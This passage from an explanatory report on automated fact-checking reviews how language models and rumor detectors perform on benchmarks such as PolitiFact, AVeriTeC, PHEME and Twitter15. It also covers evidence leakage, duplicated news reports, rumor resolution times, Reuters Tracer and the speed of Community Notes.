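Missing evidence can count against a claim. If a president died, every major news outlet would report it, so DuckDuckGo's system should have treated the claim that Trump had died of rabies as doubtful when a search found only one obscure page about it. Missing coverage is much weaker evidence against a claim about an arrest in a small port, because there may be no reporter there.

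### Language models and PolitiFact's ratings

A Stanford-led study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested how much different kinds of help improve a language model's verdicts. The team asked 15 models to rate claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that it didn't have enough information. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones are much stronger.

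The table gives macro-F1 on 6,137 claims for six of the models. Choosing a rating at random would score about 0.16.

| Model | Built-in knowledge | Own web search | PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |
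| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |

Standard models that relied on built-in knowledge scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average, and one scored slightly lower than its standard version. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but didn't help Google's, which almost never cited a page.

The curated evidence in the last column raised macro-F1 by 233% on average. It came from a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model received six summaries, they included the one for the claim being checked 98% of the time. A model could therefore do well by recognizing the matching claim and copying the verdict. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

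DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the models received summaries that included the verdicts. Removing the verdicts would have better tested whether the models could judge evidence.

The results show that claim matching works well when a fact check exists, but often there won't be one. Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) says that during the 2024 British election campaign, the charity's software analyzed 142,909 articles, transcripts and posts, while its staff produced about 217 verdicts. These figures don't give a coverage rate, because many of the texts contained nothing worth checking, but a gate clearly couldn't rely on finding a match for most sentences.

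The models also often abstained at the wrong times. DeVerna and colleagues found that they often refused to give a rating when the matching summary was there, and often gave one when it was missing. DeepSeek-V3 with the summaries had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.84, which suggests that most of its failures were refusals. For a publisher, a refusal is safer than a wrong rating.

### Results when systems must find the evidence

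AVeriTeC is a standard test of how well systems verify claims using evidence from the web. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), the original collection has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organizations. In the AVeriTeC competitions, a correct verdict counts only if the system also finds enough of the evidence that human annotators found. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) report the first competition in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, and Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report the second in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. The third competition, AVerImaTeC, uses claims that combine text and images.

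| Competition | Test claims | Refuted claims | Evidence required | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | 1,215 | 66.5% | Enough word overlap with the annotators' evidence | 63% |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | 1,000 | 71.9% | More than half the facts in the annotators' evidence | 33.2% |
| AVerImaTeC 2026 | 352 | 78.1% | At least 30% of the annotators' evidence | 54.5% |

The fall from 63% to 33.2% followed changes to the rules, so it doesn't mean that systems got worse. In 2025 the organizers allowed only models that teams could run on a single graphics card, set a limit of one minute per claim and changed how they scored evidence. Under the old scoring method, Ullrich and Drchal's winning system would have scored 41%, and the organizers' own baseline would have scored 50%, beating every entry.

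False claims dominate all three test sets because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), a paper from one of the competing teams, warns that this makes the score a poor guide to performance in real use. News summaries contain mostly true statements, and the 2025 winner scored only 18% on true claims, against 40% on false ones. It also scored only 17% on numerical claims, which would include death tolls. These low scores reflect both wrong verdicts and failures to find the expected evidence, so a gate would not necessarily call 82% of true sentences false.

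Systems did even worse on uncertain claims. In 2025, none scored above 10% on claims labeled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", and the 2026 winner got none of the "not enough evidence" claims right. Akhtar and colleagues also asked people to judge the evidence that the 2025 systems had found. When people thought it was insufficient, the systems still called the claim supported 30% of the time and refuted 41% of the time. These percentages imply a sample of only about 37 cases. Calling such claims supported is the more serious error for a publisher, because the gate would approve them without enough evidence.

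A stronger model still needs good retrieval. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. The model was 81.0% accurate with the claim alone, 87.3% with the annotators' evidence and only 38.1% with passages from a simple word-matching search. The paper concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck. That seems right, although the model may have answered "not enough evidence" when the search returned irrelevant passages. The test counts that answer as an error, but it would be sensible behavior for a gate. The model may also have learned the verdicts on these claims from its training data, which would inflate the 81.0%.

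### Evidence from after the claim

Evidence leakage occurs when a system is tested with evidence it could not have found when the news broke, which makes it look better than it would be on fresh news. A system tested on the ferry rumor a year later would find the midnight police statement, or a fact check headlined "No, police did not arrest the ferry captain", and correctly answer "refuted". Neither was available at nine o'clock on the night of the accident.

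*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) counts evidence as leaked if it relies on somebody's verification of the claim or reveals something unknown when the claim appeared. A page published after the claim isn't always a leak, since it might repeat facts already available. Removing the original fact check isn't always enough to prevent leaks, because other organizations may have checked the same claim or repeated the verdict, as *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out.

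Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how later evidence affects accuracy by testing Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on 2,513 AVeriTeC claims. The annotators were supposed to use only evidence from before each claim, but 18.8% of the answers with a reliable date came from later pages. The model was 78.2% accurate with only the earlier evidence and 84.4% accurate with all the evidence, a difference of 6.3 points before rounding.

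Only part of that gain came from hindsight. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence dated before the claim, so the model had no evidence to use in the first condition. Later evidence raised accuracy by 9.0 points on these claims and by 3.1 points on the rest. They treat 3.1 points as the upper limit for strict hindsight, because their method also discarded pages that might have been early but had no usable date. The 9.0-point gain also matters to publishers, because it is normal for breaking news to have no evidence yet.

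The model's memory is a second source of hindsight. Lu and Setiawan had Qwen judge claims without evidence, first as written and then with the names hidden. Qwen gave full confidence to the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but rejected it when the names and date were hidden. Across the test, the share of true claims it correctly identified fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy dropped by only three points because the model also rejected more false claims. A much older model, trained before almost all of these events, didn't show the same drop.

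A language model's memory of its training data does not always determine how well a system checks claims. In the 2026 competition, the winning system scored 73% on claims from after its language model's training cutoff and 53% on earlier ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events was easier to find. But only 22 claims came from after the cutoff. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) also found that models can answer some new claims from older facts, such as an established government policy.

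### Freezing the evidence

A fair test should give the system only evidence that was available when the summary was due. Researchers would save copies of web pages then and let the system search only those copies. As in a fair test on threads, the events would also have to be newer than the model's training data.

Many researchers instead ask a search engine for pages from before a certain date. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) does this for its QuanTemp++ collection and also removes more than 150 fact-checking sites. The date filter seems to have worked fairly well there. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1% of the collection's evidence was later than the claim, and that this later evidence made almost no difference to accuracy.

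Date filters can fail badly in other settings. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested them on nearly 400 forecasting questions. Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. One page from 2017 listed missile launches up to 2023 because its owners had kept updating it. Another old article had a sidebar linking to current news. These questions were not fact checks, and older ones had more leaks, but searches for fact-checking could have the same problem because news sites also update their articles and add links to later stories.

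A program can check each result's content as well as its date. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter and found later information in 1.37% of them. This rate is much lower, but even one leaked page can settle a claim. Breaking news also needs a cutoff set to the hour, not just the day. Lu and Setiawan kept pages from the day of the claim, so their evidence could have included a correction published that evening.

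Freezing the pages doesn't remove every unfair advantage. AVeriTeC's 2025 organizers collected about 1,000 web addresses per claim, all for pages available before the claim. But they took some search terms from the annotators' questions and answers, and added the annotators' evidence to the collection. In a small check, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6 of 20 claims, while the organizers' full set of searches found it for 19. A live gate would have no annotators' answers to guide its search.

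### Several reports with one origin

A gate can reach the wrong verdict even from genuine, timely articles if it counts copies as separate confirmations. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample would often have included only one article from a matching pair. Most copies came from news agencies, from outlets with the same owner, or from syndication, in which a publisher sells an article to others.

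As with copied replies, four copies of an agency report add little or no evidence to the original. The other newsrooms might have checked the story themselves before publishing, which would add some evidence, but a gate shouldn't be designed on the assumption that they did.

Copies can also lose information. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how local newspapers shorten agency stories to fit the available space. If an editor cuts the sentence "police have not confirmed the arrest", the copy sounds more certain than the original.

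The rule that Ullrich and Drchal use to choose passages removes some repetition, but it can still select an exact copy of a passage already chosen. For example, a copy with a similarity of 0.9 to the claim scores 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.425. A police statement with a similarity of 0.7 to the claim and 0.5 to the chosen passage scores 0.75 × 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.400, so the system picks the copy.

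A gate should therefore group near-copies before it weighs the evidence, and count each group once. Text comparison would catch most word-for-word copies, but not an agency story that a reporter has rewritten. To catch those, the gate would have to look for phrases such as "according to Reuters" and trace each article to its original source. Five articles that all cite the same post from the quay should count as one source.

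### Choosing between replies and documents

Replies may exist before any newspaper has covered an event, and one of them may come from a witness. But they seldom prove anything by themselves, and verdicts based on them can reflect popularity rather than truth. Documents can contain proof, such as a court record or a police statement, and an editor can read the passage a verdict is based on. Published documents can also be wrong, though. A search for the Brownsville storage company would have found a professional-looking website with false claims.

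These scores don't show which method is better. The three-task model's 0.396 on PHEME is a macro-F1 score for choosing among three labels, while AVeriTeC's 33.2% counts a label only if the system also retrieves the right evidence. The tests also use different claims, and AVeriTeC's come from fact-checkers, who usually choose claims they have some chance of settling.

A gate could also use the leads in replies to improve its search. Searching for "ferry captain arrested" might return only copies of the rumor, but the gate could use the reply about a passenger to search for "ferry passenger arrested". Its verdict would depend on what the search confirmed, so it wouldn't need to assess whether the person replying was honest.

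## How soon a verdict can be given

Three things can delay a verdict on the ferry captain's arrest. The system needs time to compute its answer. It may also need to wait for replies or news reports, because there is little to read in the first few minutes. And the public cannot know what happened until the police make their statement at midnight.

Faster computers shorten only the first delay. A better model may shorten the second, if it can reach the same answer from fewer replies. Neither shortens the third. At nine o'clock the right output is "unverified", and a system that answers "false" has made a lucky guess. An editor could shorten the wait by phoning the police, who know the truth all along, but a program that only reads published text has to wait until somebody publishes it.

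### How long rumors stay open

While building PHEME, Zubiaga and colleagues also measured the third delay, the time from a rumor's first appearance on Twitter to the tweet that resolved it. The median was about 2 hours for true rumors and more than 14 for false ones. The vast majority of true rumors were resolved within five hours, but many false ones took more than ten, typically 15 to 20.

A likely reason is that officials announce real arrests as part of their job. Before they deny a false report of an arrest, they have to hear about it, check it and decide that it deserves a response.

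The medians probably understate the wait. Of the 330 threads in the study, 103 never reached an answer. The journalists found a resolving tweet for only 129 of the other 227. Some of the missing answers may have appeared outside Twitter, but others may have come after the team stopped collecting data, and those would have raised the medians. The threads with a resolving tweet also came from only 41 stories, so a few slow stories could have had a large effect on the medians.

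A rumor's age is therefore some evidence about whether it is true. If nobody has confirmed the captain's arrest after ten hours, the rumor is less likely to be true than it seemed at first. But it may also be one of the many claims that nobody ever settles, so a gate should keep the word "unconfirmed" and not change the verdict to "false" just because time has passed.

People share rumors much faster than anyone resolves them. Posts that appeared before a rumor was resolved got a burst of retweets in the first few minutes that faded in less than 20 minutes. In the Charlie Hebdo threads, 96% of retweets went to posts about claims that were still unverified.

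A gate can't avoid the wait by accepting the first report from a well-known outlet. Zubiaga and colleagues found that news organizations tended to post statements that looked certain and came with evidence, but that these often turned out to be unverified and led to false rumors.

### Choosing when to stop reading

A system has more control over the second delay, because it can decide how many replies to wait for. Zeng and colleagues treat early rumor detection as a stopping problem. Their system reads the posts in a thread in order, and after each one it either waits for the next or gives a final answer. It has to answer if it reaches the last post.

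Waiting usually brings more evidence, but it gives the rumor more time to spread. Waiting can also make the verdict less accurate, because jokes and unrelated arguments may mislead the model.

The usual measure of speed is the early rate, the average share of a thread that the system reads before answering:

early rate = (1/N) × Σ (posts read before the answer / all posts in the thread)

N is the number of threads, and a lower rate is better. Suppose a system handles three threads:

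| Thread | Posts read | Posts in total | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry captain arrested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Ferry had no radar | 5 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Passenger missing | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The early rate is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.35. The system read only 10 of the 64 posts, or 16%, but every thread counts equally, so the short thread raises the average.

Researchers can calculate the early rate only after a thread has ended, because no one can know its final length while replies are still arriving. The rate also doesn't measure how many minutes the system waited. Two replies might arrive within seconds under a celebrity's post but take three hours under a bystander's.

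### A small agent that calls a language model

A language model could determine when a thread contains enough for a verdict, but it would have to process the whole thread again after every reply. A thread of 50 posts could take 50 calls, each longer than the last. The method that Zeng and colleagues presented at KDD 2026, a data mining conference, needs only one call per thread.

A small neural network called the agent monitors the thread and decides whether to wait for more posts or stop. It is the only part of the system that needs training. BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, turns the posts so far into a list of numbers, which the agent passes through two layers of 64 units each to make its decision. When the agent stops, a larger language model classifies the same posts as a rumor or not.

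Training could reward correct answers and penalize waiting, but the balance is hard to get right. ERD, an older system, penalizes wrong early answers heavily and waiting lightly. In this team's tests, it read every thread to the end.

Zeng and colleagues used imitation learning instead, in which the agent learns to copy examples of good decisions. To produce the examples, they took 50 labeled threads, ran the language model after every post and compared its answers with the correct label. Suppose a thread really is a rumor, and after its six posts the model answers no, yes, no, yes, yes, yes. This thread gives two examples, and a third kind comes from threads on which the model fails:

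- The early-action example stops at the second post, where the model is right for the first time.
- The conservative example stops at the fourth post, because the model is right there and doesn't change its answer again.
- A misleading example comes from a thread on which the model is still wrong at the end. If its answers about another rumor are yes, no, no, no, the example stops at the second post, where the wrong answer becomes permanent. The agent learns to avoid decisions like this one.

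The researchers could pick these stopping points because they knew the correct label and the rest of the thread. The agent has neither when it runs, so it has to learn to recognize such points from the posts so far.

During training, another network tries to tell the agent's decisions from those in the examples. The harder this is, the smaller the distance between them. The agent tries to minimize:

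0.7 × distance from conservative examples + 0.15 × distance from early-action examples − 0.15 × distance from misleading examples − 0.01 × randomness

The last term rewards a little randomness, which makes the agent try different stopping points. Most of the weight is on the conservative examples. When the team shifted weight to the other two kinds, the agent generally stopped sooner, but its answers became less accurate.

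On PHEME, the agent improved the macro-F1 of all three language models:

| Language model | First post only | With the agent | Early rate with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.604 | 0.646 | 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.571 | 0.590 | 27.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.457 | 0.478 | 28.3% |

The best version gained 0.042 by reading 20.5% of the posts. This improvement is modest but larger than the variation between the team's five runs. The agent also helped, to varying degrees, on three other collections. It did better than giving GPT-4o mini everything posted within a fixed period of 1, 6, 12, 24 or 36 hours.

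A fifth of a thread may be very little text. The rumor threads that Zubiaga and colleagues originally collected for PHEME average about 13 posts, and 20.5% of that is between two and three posts. The agent would then be waiting for only one or two replies.

All three language models are small or old by current standards. A stronger model might extract enough from the first post that waiting for replies would not help, or it might make better use of the replies. The models also output only "rumor" or "non-rumor", which is enough for a gate that adds the word "unconfirmed".

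### Reuters Tracer

Reuters has used a system, Tracer, that works in minutes. *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh et al., 2017) describes how it searched more than 12 million tweets a day, about 2% of Twitter, for breaking news. When three tweets with similar content appeared, Tracer treated them as an event, picked one as a headline and gave the event a veracity score between −1 and 1.

With so few tweets, the score depended heavily on the source. Tracer followed retweets and links back to their origin and searched for the earliest tweet about the event. A link to a satirical site, for example, counted strongly against the story. As more tweets arrived, other models also weighed the posts that supported, questioned or denied the story.

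Tracer's computing took about 40 milliseconds, but gathering enough evidence for a good enough score could take far longer. During the mass shooting in Las Vegas in October 2017, Tracer detected the event at 1:22 a.m. from a witness's tweet. The event reached the higher veracity score required for an automatic feed to Reuters' clients at about 1:39, 17 minutes later. Reuters sent its own alert at 1:49, ten minutes after that.

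The wait was shorter in two other cases. News of a terror attack in New York reached the feed within three minutes of being detected. News of the murder of the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia scored high from the start and appeared at once, almost an hour before Reuters reported it.

Liu and colleagues compared Tracer with six large news organizations on 66 major stories from 2015 to 2017. Tracer was ahead by an average of 27 minutes on unexpected events and by 53 minutes when the first tweet came from a local source such as a fire department. It was behind on expected news, such as election results, which journalists were already following. But the team chose stories that had become major news, so the test measures how early Tracer reported real events, not how many false ones it would have reported as quickly.

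Among the sampled events that Tracer rated as newsworthy, its positive veracity scores were right 98% of the time after three tweets and 99% after 30. Accepting all of these events would have worked just as well, because 99% were true. The scores helped more with stories of local interest, where 91% were true and positive scores were right 96% of the time after three tweets.

Tracer was much less reliable at recognizing falsehoods. When it flagged an event as a rumor after three tweets, the event was false 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues put its accuracy on emerging rumors and fake news at 60–70%. A gate with the same record would be fast enough for breaking news, but more than a third of its early warnings would be wrong.

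### Community Notes

On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers can attach corrections to misleading posts through Community Notes. One volunteer proposes a note and others rate it. The note appears to all users only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. A correction therefore has to wait for someone to write it and then for others to rate it.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. Among posts that got a helpful note, the median time from the post to its first helpful note was 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some notes came very late. The median time from writing a note to its reaching helpful status was 6.2 hours. Across the program's history, raters reached agreement on only 11.5% of notes.

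Two studies of health posts suggest that the wait for a note to be written has become shorter. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until somebody wrote a note and another 7.2 until raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports 6.1 to 7.1 hours for the first step, depending on the type of post, and 6.4 to 7.3 for the second. AI may have contributed, since X began to let language models propose notes in September 2025. But the two studies may cover different kinds of posts, so the comparison is rough.

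AI doesn't automatically make the first note arrive sooner. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. On the 814 posts that received both AI and human notes, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note appeared. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could respond as soon as they noticed it. Raters liked the AI notes better on average, but 13.1% of them reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes, probably in part because late notes get fewer ratings.

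X's own AI writer was faster by June 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that this AI wrote 52% of the notes shown to users that month. On posts where somebody else also proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. The 60% figure isn't directly comparable with Li and Bakker's, which counts notes instead of posts.

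Much of the speed came from seeing posts sooner. AI writers can start on a post only once it appears in one of four feeds, which X sorts by how strongly users have signaled that a post needs a note. The smallest feed contains the posts with the most requests, and their median age on arrival is 604 minutes. The largest accepts weaker signals, such as a user asking X's chatbot whether a post is true, and is open only to writers with a good record. Even there, the median age on arrival is 185 minutes, though a tenth of posts arrive within nine minutes of being posted.

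The note must then wait for people to rate it. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) argues that ratings are now the main bottleneck. Of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about one in nine. Laprevotte also estimates that X takes 20 minutes to process new ratings and holds a successful note for another 45 minutes before showing it.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind five notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule would have published shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier. That would help, but earlier studies that Laprevotte cites found that about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note appeared.

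The time a Community Note takes to appear is a different measure from the one in the PHEME study, because some notes correct claims that fact-checkers disproved long ago, and the delay depends partly on how soon volunteers take an interest. Still, a gate that waited for a note before publishing would usually wait until the next day, and most posts would never get a note.

### After the correction appears

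A chatbot can keep repeating a false claim even after a correction appears. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking chatbots neutral questions about claims shortly before it published its own articles on them, and again afterwards. It tested three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

The results, published in August, list 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before Full Fact's articles appeared and six after. Some entries cover several chatbots. The fact checks often helped. Several chatbots had treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all of them gave corrected answers after Full Fact's article appeared. Others cited the charity's articles in their new answers.

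Five of the six later errors had persisted from earlier. Two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real, although Grok had corrected the same mistake. The sixth error was new. After the fact check, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but claimed that he was not the mayor.

These tests don't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos, which a summary of written news would seldom need to identify. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface and supplied links to posts instead of the images.

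A gate's design would still need to account for this last delay. The midnight statement clears the ferry captain only if the system finds it and replaces the old summary. The Mamdani answer also shows why the gate should check every sentence of a corrected summary, including those that were right the first time.

### How long a summary can wait

The time available for a verdict depends on the product. A search engine has to answer within seconds. A news alert has perhaps half an hour, based on the Las Vegas case, in which Reuters sent its alert 27 minutes after Tracer detected the first reports. A morning summary of the previous evening's news might have ten hours.

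| What the gate waits for | Time it takes | Ready for an alert after 30 minutes? | Ready for a summary after 10 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracer's computing | 40 milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| A high enough score from Tracer | 0 to 17 minutes in three cases | Yes | Yes |
| The answer to a true rumor | Median of about 2 hours | Usually not | Usually |
| The answer to a false rumor | Median of over 14 hours | Usually not | Often not |
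| A helpful Community Note | Median of 15.3 hours | Very rarely | Usually not |
| A professional fact check | Median of 4 days | No | Very rarely |

Laprevotte cites the last figure, which comes from the 2022 US midterm elections and measures the time from a false story's first appearance to its fact check.

A gate checking an alert can therefore usually determine that a claim is unconfirmed, but not whether it is true. It could publish the ferry's grounding, which the coastguard has confirmed, and leave out the unconfirmed arrest. Holding the whole alert would also keep accurate news from readers.

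The morning summary is in a better position because most true rumors have been resolved by then, though many false ones are still open. If a claim is still unresolved after ten hours, that is therefore evidence against it, and an editor would be wrong to assume that it must have some truth to it because it is still circulating.

Checking a summary of a finished article can be faster because the reporter has already spent time on the story. If the reporter phoned the police before writing, the article may contain the answer, and the gate only has to check that the summary repeats it correctly, which takes seconds. Because computing is the shortest of the delays, the gate could also search again every few minutes after publication and update the summary when the police make a statement.

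## Accuracy on new events and under manipulation

A fast system can still be wrong about a new story. Published scores often don't reflect this weakness, because many researchers test systems on the same stories they used to train them.

### Learning the story instead of the signs of falsehood

Most researchers split a collection of posts at random, with perhaps 70% for training and the rest for choosing settings and testing. If a collection contains 80 posts about the ferry captain's arrest, all labeled false, about 56 would end up in the training data. The model could then get the others right by learning that "captain" and "arrested" together mean "false". It would then mislabel true posts the next time police really arrest a captain.

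*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) reports that Twitter15, a widely used collection of 1,490 posts, contains 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 are labeled "true", and 78 contain his name.

*True or False* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2021) examined which words BERT relied on to separate true posts from false ones. In the Twitter15 collection, BERT associated "Paul" with true posts and "Obama" with false ones. In Twitter16, a similar collection, it associated "Sydney" with true posts. The researchers then rewrote the posts containing these words to mean the opposite and swapped their labels. BERT's accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on Twitter15 and from 91% to 69% on Twitter16. The version trained on Twitter15 also labeled as false both a short test sentence saying that human blood is generally blue and another saying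 that it is generally red.

Ni and colleagues propose giving a model credit for a claim only if it also labels the claim's opposite correctly. A newsroom could do this with little effort, using pairs such as "police arrested the captain" and "police did not arrest the captain".

News summaries may make the problem worse, because they lose a post's style but keep its names.

Wu and Hooi found two more flaws in these collections. The makers of Twitter16 merged posts from several older datasets, and every post from one of them is true. Those posts also spread quickly and drew few responses, so a graph model could learn to recognize which dataset a post came from instead of whether it is true. Some labels are also wrong. One tweet in Twitter15 linked to an authentic Reuters photo related to Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, but it is labeled "false" because it shared keywords with a claim about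 a fabricated image.

### Testing on later posts

A chronological split trains a model on earlier posts and tests it on later ones, which is closer to how a newsroom would use it. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) compared chronological and random splits on four collections. The table gives BERT's macro-F1. "Near-copies" are test posts that differ from a training post by no more than about 20 characters.

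| Collection | What BERT had to separate | Random split | Chronological split | Near-copies in the random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | True and false posts | 0.879 | 0.529 | 23% |
| Twitter16 | True and false posts | 0.915 | 0.472 | 31% |
| PHEME | Rumors and non-rumors | 0.848 | 0.737 | 16% |
| Weibo | Debunked rumors and media posts | 0.912 | 0.875 | 14% |

BERT lost almost all of its apparent skill on the two Twitter collections, since guessing between two labels scores about 0.50. On Twitter15, it labeled 85 of the 148 later posts correctly, whereas always choosing the test's more common label would have been right 96 times.

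Near-copies explain only a little of this. In the random test on Twitter15, BERT got all 35 near-copies right, but it also got 102 of the other 114 posts (89%) right. It must have learned mostly from different posts about the same stories, so deleting duplicates would not make a random split fair.

The drops on PHEME and Weibo were smaller, but both tests were easier than they seem. PHEME's later posts include 480 rumors, and its last big event, the Germanwings crash, has only 238. The rest must concern an earlier event that the model had partly trained on, probably the Charlie Hebdo attack. When the team left out whole events instead, BERT scored 0.707. In the Weibo collection, the rumors come from a debunking service and the other posts from news media. A model could do well by recognizing how news media write, which would not help it check summaries, because they always read like news.

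Performance drops even more when predicting whether a rumor is true. A model in *On Unifying Misinformation Detection* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2021) had an F1 score of 0.925 on PHEME rumors but a macro-F1 of 0.447 on unseen events, though the second test may have used an extra label.

### Do replies help with new stories?

In principle, replies should make a model depend less on names, because people might question a false story about a ferry in much the same way as one about a shooting.

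*Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models that also use replies, user profiles or images. Bi-GCN, a graph model that passes information up and down the reply tree, fell from 83.8% accuracy to 41.5% on Twitter15 and from 85.4% to 48.9% on Twitter16. The tests had four labels, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Some of what Bi-GCN had learned therefore carried over, but not much. Its F1 for false rumors on Twitter15 dropped from 0.841 to 0.386.

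The team also trained models on the newest posts and tested them on the oldest. Bi-GCN's accuracy on Twitter15 was 49.8%, still far below its accuracy on the random split. Changes in language over time therefore can't be the whole explanation. Testing on different stories from those in the training data was enough to lower accuracy.

On the two Weibo collections, a model that received only the replies, without the opening post, was up to 94% accurate even with chronological splits. This may overstate how much replies would help a gate, because the researchers suspect that some of them contained the debunking, which a gate would not have in the first hour.

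Wu and Hooi kept all posts about an event on the same side of the train-test split and tested eight models, four of which use data on how a post spreads. The best accuracy fell from 89.2% to 42.8% on Twitter15, from 90.2% to 44.3% on Twitter16, and from 69.2% to 43.4% on a balanced sample of PHEME.

### Moving to another collection

A harder test is to train a model on one collection and test it on another, where different people chose the claims and assigned the labels. Ni and colleagues trained BERT on each of five collections in turn. Its F1 was 0.82 to 0.91 on held-out posts from the same collection but mostly below 0.60 on the other collections, and they describe these results as worse than random prediction.

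Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models* that that study mistakenly treats PHEME's non-rumors as true and its rumors as false, although many of the rumors proved true. The results that involve PHEME are therefore unreliable, but the other results still support the study's conclusion. Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain equal shares of true and false posts in this test, so guessing would score about 0.50. Models trained on headlines from two fact-checking sites scored between 0.33 and 0.47 on them.

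Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues avoided this confusion and used whole threads. They also built COVID-RV, a collection of 775 Twitter conversations from 2020 about 62 false claims, such as that 5G causes the coronavirus. A thread counts as false if its opening tweet agrees with the claim and as true if it disagrees.

Accuracy fell sharply when systems were trained on one collection and tested on another, even when both collections came from the same period. Bi-GCN was 88.6% accurate when trained and tested on Twitter15, 40.0% when trained on PHEME and tested on Twitter15, and 17.9% when trained on Twitter15 and tested on PHEME. In that last test, the older and simpler branchLSTM scored highest. A newsroom therefore can't pick the best system for new events by choosing the one that scores highest on a benchmark.

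On COVID-RV, the paper reports that all the models had a lower macro-F1 than a program that always answers "true", which would score 0.285. That comparison is unfair because most of the models could also answer "unverified" or "non-rumor", labels that never occur in COVID-RV, and the average counted each of these labels as a zero. Using only the scores for "true" and "false", the best model reaches 0.43, which is better than always answering "true" but worse than a coin toss, which would score about 0.49.

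When the models trained on Twitter15 labeled a thread false, they were right 50–68% of the time, depending on the model (this rate is their precision). Because 62% of all the threads were false, the label added almost no information.

Training on three extra labeled threads per claim from the new event raised BERT's accuracy from 3% to 60%, but BERT had mainly learned to answer "false". It found 98% of the false threads and only 16% of the true ones. A gate that behaved like this would hold back most accurate summaries about the pandemic.

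The study does offer a way to anticipate trouble. It measures how far the vocabulary of the new posts is from that of the training posts:

distance = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of words in the new posts that are word i, and qᵢ is its share in the training posts. Across 13 pairings of training and test data, the correlation between this distance and average accuracy was −0.76. The pairings overlap, so the exact figure is uncertain. A gate could calculate the distance before anyone knows which claims are true, and give its verdicts less weight when the distance is large.

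### A language model that lost little

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test of their stopping agent, the small network that determines when a language model should classify a thread. They trained one version on PHEME and another on COVID-19 posts, then tested both on COVID-19 posts. The task was to separate rumors from non-rumors.

| System | Macro-F1, trained on COVID-19 posts | Macro-F1, trained on PHEME | Share of score lost |
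|---|---|---|---|
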